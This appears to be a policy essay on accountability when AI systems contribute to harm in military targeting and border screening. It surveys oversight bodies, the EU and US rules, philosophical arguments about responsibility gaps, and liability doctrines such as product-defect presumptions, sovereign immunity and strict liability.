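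Members of Congress often have trouble getting access to secret programmes, and those who get it may not understand the technology. Suppose 10% of congressional staff have the necessary clearance and 5% understand machine learning. If the two are unrelated, only one in 200 would meet both conditions. Congress can train or hire people, so this problem is easier to solve than the opacity of a large model.

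Judges rarely see these cases. Deeks expects them to usually defer to the government when they do, partly because they are unfamiliar with the technology. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors, which makes it harder for journalists to provide some of the scrutiny that judges do not.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, seem better placed because they can hold security clearances and demand internal records. But they can generally only recommend changes. The defense secretary can also stop his department's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must be told within 30 days if he does. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, which gives their successors a reason to be cautious.

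Deeks is persuasive about why these checks are weak, but the two boxes, official secrecy and the opacity of AI, do not weaken them equally in every case. The Pentagon's report on Minab, its interviews and the history of the database entry are all readable, but officials have kept them secret. Congress could learn most of what it wants to know about the strike without anyone understanding a neural network. The AI's opacity would matter more if the dispute were about why a model had ranked the school above another target.

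The government can also disclose such information when it chooses. Just Security reports that in June, while House Democrats were still waiting for an answer about AI's part in the Minab strike, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. He said that a government version of xAI's Grok model had contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

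### What Congress could ask

In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urged members in November to question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The July article in Just Security describes what the senators' bills leave unresolved, and those points would make good questions for a hearing.

Several of the questions concern human review. How much time, information and independence do operators need for their approval to count as a safeguard? Can someone who has to validate hundreds of recommendations quickly still exercise judgment? Do operators examine the data and intermediate steps, or only the final recommendation? An official could partly answer the first two with figures, such as the median time per target and the share of targets that reviewers rejected. The third question is the most relevant to Minab, because the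 mistake was in the data.

The Senate bills do not specify which records would let an investigator reconstruct a decision, or whether tests should measure technical accuracy, compliance with the law or harm to civilians. A system could recognise buildings very accurately but be poor at detecting that children use one of them. None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military adopts an AI system, or a review after such a system contributes to deaths.

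The rules also barely cover the early stages of targeting. AI can nominate targets and analyze people's daily movements, and these steps may settle most of the decision before a commander approves a strike. Other early uses may add little risk, such as sorting satellite images for an analyst who then checks the result.

### International talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, although the UN Secretary-General called for one by 2026. Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few countries that oppose binding rules can block them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

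A definition limited to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own would exclude Maven and Lavender, because a person formally approves each strike. The UN General Assembly has opened a second, broader discussion of AI in the military domain. Governments and other groups held informal exchanges under resolution 80/58 in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch prepared recommendations for them. These exchanges can shape later negotiations but do not bind anyone.

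Existing law, including the duty to verify targets, still applies. But that duty does not specify what records armed forces must keep, so a state can breach it and have no evidence showing how.

### Should security agencies be exempt?

The American government's main argument is speed. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that earlier rules had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also says the 2024 memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Delaying better software by a year can lead to deaths if it would have helped soldiers find an enemy sooner or avoid harming a civilian.

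Agencies also commonly argue that public details of a system could help an enemy evade it, and that armed forces may not need a regulator designed for companies because they already answer to the law of war, military courts and an elected government.

EPIC, an American privacy group, replies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but gives agencies little information on how to do so. It contrasts the memorandum with the concrete steps in the framework that Trump rescinded. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Patriot accidents of 2003 support his concern by showing that unreliable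 automation can kill the people it is supposed to protect.

The case for an exemption is strongest for public disclosure, and fairly strong for a second reviewer when a missile is seconds away. It is weak for logs, because logging hardly slows a system down and an agency can keep the log classified. Courts and elected governments can't judge a decision without evidence, so the argument that armed forces already answer to them is a reason to keep logs.

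The AI Act exempts exclusively military systems from all its requirements, including those for logs, explanations and human review. A narrower exemption could let armed forces keep their systems off the public register but still require them to store the input, model version, warnings and approvals for each strike. The EU probably could not impose this requirement, because its treaties leave national security to the member states, but each national parliament could.

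The main rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Rule | Logs | Explanation | Human review | Enforcement | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for police and borders | Automatic; kept at least six months | Limited right for affected people | Trained overseers; two people for biometric matches | National authorities; fines for public bodies are optional | Military, defence and national security; two-person check for police and borders |
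| Council of Europe convention | Records of significant systems | Enough to contest a decision | General duty of oversight | Each country's own bodies | National defence; national security if a country chooses |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Auditable technology; no set period | For relevant personnel | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | The Pentagon | Decision-support software; cyber tools |
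| 2024 national security framework | Yearly list of high-impact uses | No general right | Trained overseers | Rescinded in June 2026 | Waivers |
| NSPM-11 | None specified | None specified | Commanders remain accountable | The executive; no rights in court | Details left to later policies, partly classified |
| M-25-21 | Monitoring; no set log format | Appeals where appropriate | Trained overseers | Agencies and OMB | National security systems; waivers |
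| White House Accord | None for individual decisions | None for affected people | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | Agencies that use the models |
| Senate defence bill (proposed) | Target selection data and logic | Operators must understand the context | Power to supervise, intervene and stop | Pentagon reviews | Little on early target development |
| House defence bill (proposed) | Auditability and traceability | Left to the Pentagon | Human responsibility and intervention | Pentagon policy | Left to the Pentagon |
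| Three frontier AI proposals | Evaluations of models | No focus on individual decisions | No focus on individual decisions | A regulator that could block models | Aimed at developers, not at agencies' decisions |

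## Who answers for harm when the decision cannot be reconstructed?

Many record-keeping rules exempt security agencies or have not yet taken effect, so victims will often have to seek a remedy without the records. Philosophers had already raised the more basic question of whether anyone deserves blame when a learning machine does something nobody could have predicted.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

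Andreas Matthias set out the argument in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
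4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody, then, is responsible for that harm.
6. Killing in war is wrong unless someone bears responsibility for the deaths.
7. Using such machines to kill in war is therefore wrong.

The claims about war come from Sparrow, who had in mind weapons that choose their own targets. His conclusion therefore does not apply directly to decision-support software like Maven.

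Critics usually reply that people can be responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. Someone who lets a dog that bites loose in a playground cannot know which child it will bite but is still responsible for the bite. Similarly, an agency can learn from tests roughly how many harmless travellers its software will flag, but not which ones.

Sparrow had considered making commanders bear this risk, as they do when they order artillery fire that may miss. He objected that this becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. Other critics question the later steps, including Daniel Tigard (2021), who argues that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, such as demanding that someone correct a fault, and that some of these still work when learning machines are involved. Peter Königs (2022) doubts that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem even if it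 existed.

Holding the agency responsible for choosing to use the system works well for errors that it knew about or should have tested for. It works less well when a system passes every reasonable test and then fails in an entirely new way. In that case, perhaps no one is culpable, though the agency may still be publicly accountable. This approach also makes lost logs less damaging, because evidence about the decision to buy and use a system is in contracts, test reports and approvals, which may survive even if the record of one traveller's score does not.

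### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the plane. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

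An operator in this position can still have been careless. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

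Missing records make this outcome more likely. The border agency's log might show the officer's name and the time he confirmed the refusal, but nothing about why the model produced a score of 87. An investigator would have evidence about the officer but almost none about the company or the managers who bought its software.

### Is accountability sometimes impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that no fair division of responsibility exists for some groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements:

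- Anyone with a share of responsibility must have helped cause the outcome.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- At least one share must be larger than a chosen minimum.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops, in which people and AI agents respond to each other. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score, which is the share of its actions that its supervisor would not have approved, multiplied by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the lowest score in the loop is Λ, nobody in it can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with *n* members, the shares then add up to at most *n* × (1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever

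Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose an analyst and two AI agents form a loop, and the lower of the agents' scores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No share can exceed 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, so the three shares add up to at most 0.84, and at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In a loop of three, this gap appears when the lower score exceeds about 0.67.

The proof assumes that each agent partly follows people and partly acts on its own, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Two rival cyber defence systems that keep reacting to each other might never settle. The proof also assumes that anyone who affects an outcome can partly foresee it, but a clerk may have no way to foresee that a typing error will contribute to a death years later. Nobody has measured these autonomy scores in a deployed system. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested 3,000 randomly generated systems and acknowledge that these tests check only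 the model's internal consistency.

The limit on predicted outcomes is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing this has a 1% chance of killing someone, and a pedestrian dies. The driver could bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and if nobody else was involved, the other 99% would belong to no one, so the gap can arise even without AI. The proof that accountability is possible below the threshold excludes such cases because it assumes that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. Serious mistakes in security decisions are often rare, so that assumption will often fail.

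Courts also do not need to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the parties who caused the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss this rule and accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can be responsible. Their theorem would not apply to the border refusal anyway, because the software scored the traveller without adapting to the officer's response, so there was no loop. Their work does give some formal support to Elish's concern, since blaming an overseer who had no influence on the outcome violates their first two requirements.

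Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that accountability is sometimes unachievable. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 with a technical perspective, seven legal and seven sociotechnical). They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. One condition, which came up only in the interviews, is that people who build or run AI systems often have no contact with the standards that apply to them. Another, which they call nominal responsibility, is that the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene.

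Nguyen and colleagues had recorded the interviews for a different project and recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so the study helps identify obstacles but does not show how common they are. OpenClaw was also an extreme case. New rules or better incentives could remove most of the obstacles, at least in principle. Accountability is strictly impossible only when it requires something that no candidate has, such as a capacity for remorse in an AI system. Victims do not need the system to feel remorse if a person or an organisation has to answer for the harm.

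### One strike and five possible defendants

Suppose a US missile hits a house abroad and kills six members of a family, none of them fighters. A targeting platform recommended striking the house, an operator reviewed the recommendation for 90 seconds, and a commander approved the strike. One company built the platform and another supplied its language model. The military kept a record of the approval but not the data or the model version behind the recommendation. A surviving son wants someone to answer for the deaths.

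| Defendant | What someone must prove | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | For a war crime, intent; for a lesser military offence, neglect of duty | Honest mistake; protection from civil claims |
| Commander | An unlawful order, or failure to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | The subordinate may have committed no crime |
| Military | Negligence that caused the deaths | Sovereign immunity |
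| Platform company | A defect or carelessness that contributed to the strike | Government contractor defence; limits on claims about combat |
| Model provider | A fault in the model that affected the recommendation | The same protections; no evidence of what the model did |

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which the United States has not joined, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. An operator who honestly but carelessly mistook the house for a militia post would lack that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, and the UN mission on Minab also described the US as reckless. But a court would still need to know what the operator saw and ignored. An American court martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for negligence, which is easier to prove but carries a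 much lighter penalty. The son could not successfully sue the operator for negligence in the United States, because a 1988 law makes the government the defendant when a federal employee was doing their job.

A commander who knowingly orders an attack on civilians is guilty of a crime for giving the order. Command responsibility separately covers crimes by subordinates whom the commander controlled. The prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. If the person operating the AI system made an honest mistake, there may be no crime to prevent or punish. Software cannot be the offending subordinate, because it cannot commit a war crime. A record of warnings that the commander dismissed could support a charge over the commander's own order, but nobody kept one in this case.

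The military's main protection from the son's lawsuit is sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a state only if it consents. The United States consents to many negligence claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, claims about combat in wartime, and many claims about officials' policy choices. If the son sued in his own country, the United States could claim the separate immunity that states have in foreign courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting people sue over war crimes committed by German forces during the Second World War. The son's government could still accuse the United States of breaking international law without identifying the person at fault, but it might find no court with jurisdiction.

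The platform company would probably rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. This defence may suit AI badly, because a contract that requires 95% accuracy barely specifies how a model should treat a particular house. The company also has to prove the defence, so losing the old model could hurt its case.

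But the company may not need to prove any of this. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of people killed on board sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when a contractor departed from the military's instructions.

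The model provider could use similar defences and add that it supplied only a component. In the United States, a component's maker is generally not liable for a faulty finished product if the component was sound and the maker had no substantial part in integrating it. To show that the language model was at fault, the son would need its output and the documents it summarised. If the model had accurately summarised a false report, the provider might have done nothing wrong. Even if the son overcame these obstacles, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege.

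The US military might still give the son a condolence payment. But it can refuse, and if it does pay, it does not have to explain the strike.

### When the law presumes a defect

In many ordinary lawsuits, victims lose if they cannot prove how a decision went wrong. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes this for defective products, and software now explicitly counts as a product. The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026.

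The claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

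Presuming a defect when a supplier withholds its records reduces the incentive to hide evidence. Suppose a supplier faces claims of €1 million each, and its records would prove a defect in 40% of cases. If the supplier always discloses them, a claim costs it €400,000 on average. If claimants have no other way to prove a defect, withholding the records reduces this cost to zero. With the presumption, withholding them costs the full €1 million if the claimant can prove the rest of the case and the supplier cannot rebut the presumption.

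The directive is less helpful when the records no longer exist, because a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The border company could say that it had replaced the old model long before anyone complained. The traveller might then argue that the case was too complex for her to prove, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. A simple improvement would be to presume a defect whenever a company cannot produce a record it had a duty to keep.

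Courts do not always need to reconstruct an individual failure. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. By analogy, if tests showed that one version of the border software often confused people with similar names, a court might treat that version as defective even though nobody could reproduce the 87.

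The directive also makes it harder for a company to shift responsibility onto an operator. Carelessness by a third party, such as the officer, does not reduce the company's liability to the victim, and the company cannot exclude that liability by contract. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. The traveller could not claim for missing a father's death unless it caused a medically recognised illness. A hospital could not claim for a wiped server. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence could cover Matthias's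 unpredictable machine, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it would usually not help the traveller against the border agency. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims that someone was at fault, including some claims against users of AI. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims, according to a draft text from the Council of the EU (2024). The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims that an agency used AI carelessly therefore still depend mainly on national law, which may give the victim much less help with missing evidence.

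### When the law presumes that the computer was right

English criminal law does almost the opposite, presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

Prosecutors used to have to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, complained that cases could fail on this technical requirement. Law Gazette reports that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the rule, and that the repeal took effect in 2000.

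By then the Post Office had introduced Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Law Gazette reports more than 900, but its count starts in 1999 and probably includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

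Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to overturn the presumption. The prosecution then has to prove that the computer was reliable. In practice, sub-postmasters could say that Horizon was wrong but could not show it, because the Post Office and its supplier controlled the system. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, notes that a High Court judge did not find until December 2019 that Horizon's errors could have caused such shortfalls.

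Along with the presumption, the Post Office's failure to properly disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults contributed to the convictions. With that information, many defendants could have challenged the evidence under the existing rule. But a rule that depends on prosecutors disclosing weaknesses in their own cases gives defendants little protection when prosecutors withhold them.

The presumption has survived attempts at reform. The government took evidence on it from January to April 2025. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed replacing it with a rule that courts could admit reasonably challenged computer evidence only if satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, left a meeting with the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules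 of criminal procedure. The proposers withdrew the amendment. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and it is unclear whether the government has changed the procedural rules since.

So much evidence now involves computers that proving each computer reliable could slow trials. The proposed amendment largely avoided this by not requiring such proof for unchallenged evidence. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that criminal courts there were still functioning.

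AI makes the presumption harder to defend. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued that both the presumption and the rule before it are outdated for systems whose outputs are uncertain. A facial recognition program can work as designed and still suggest an innocent person, so a court that presumes the program worked correctly still knows very little about whether it found the right person.

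### Strict liability, funds and a named official

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. States have accepted this for other dangerous technology. A 1972 treaty makes a country liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. A similar rule for AI-assisted strikes would let the surviving son claim compensation without knowing what the model had recommended, as long as he could show that the missile was American and his relatives were civilians.

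The rule would not settle whether the victims were civilians or whether a traveller was harmless. It could also encourage an agency to pay quickly and change nothing, particularly if the money came from the general budget. Charging the unit that used the system would give its managers a stronger reason to reduce errors. Armed forces are unlikely to accept such a rule for combat soon, but a border agency would find it harder to argue that it cannot afford to compensate people it wrongly turns away.

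A compensation fund can pay even when no defendant is liable. The EU directive lets countries use such funds when victims of defective products cannot get compensation from anyone else, preferably without public money. Suppose a border agency screens 50 million travellers a year and wrongly refuses 500. Paying each of them €20,000 would cost €10 million, or 20 cents per traveller screened, which the agency could collect from its software suppliers. A government can also pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed by the USS Vincennes. Such payments help families, but they do not oblige anyone to explain what happened or prevent it from happening again.

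A named official can provide an explanation, which money does not. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign senior managers to their main areas of responsibility, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An agency could name someone for each AI system before using it. Senator Schiff's proposal to name a commander for each engagement has the same appeal, but a commander who has no say over the software or its data could be blamed for failures they could not control.

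The official should therefore have the power to reject or switch off the system, and should answer for what they control, such as testing, staffing and records. It would be unfair to blame them for every wrong score. In the border case, the official probably could not have prevented the error that produced the score of 87, but might have to explain to a court why the agency kept the score and threw away the data.
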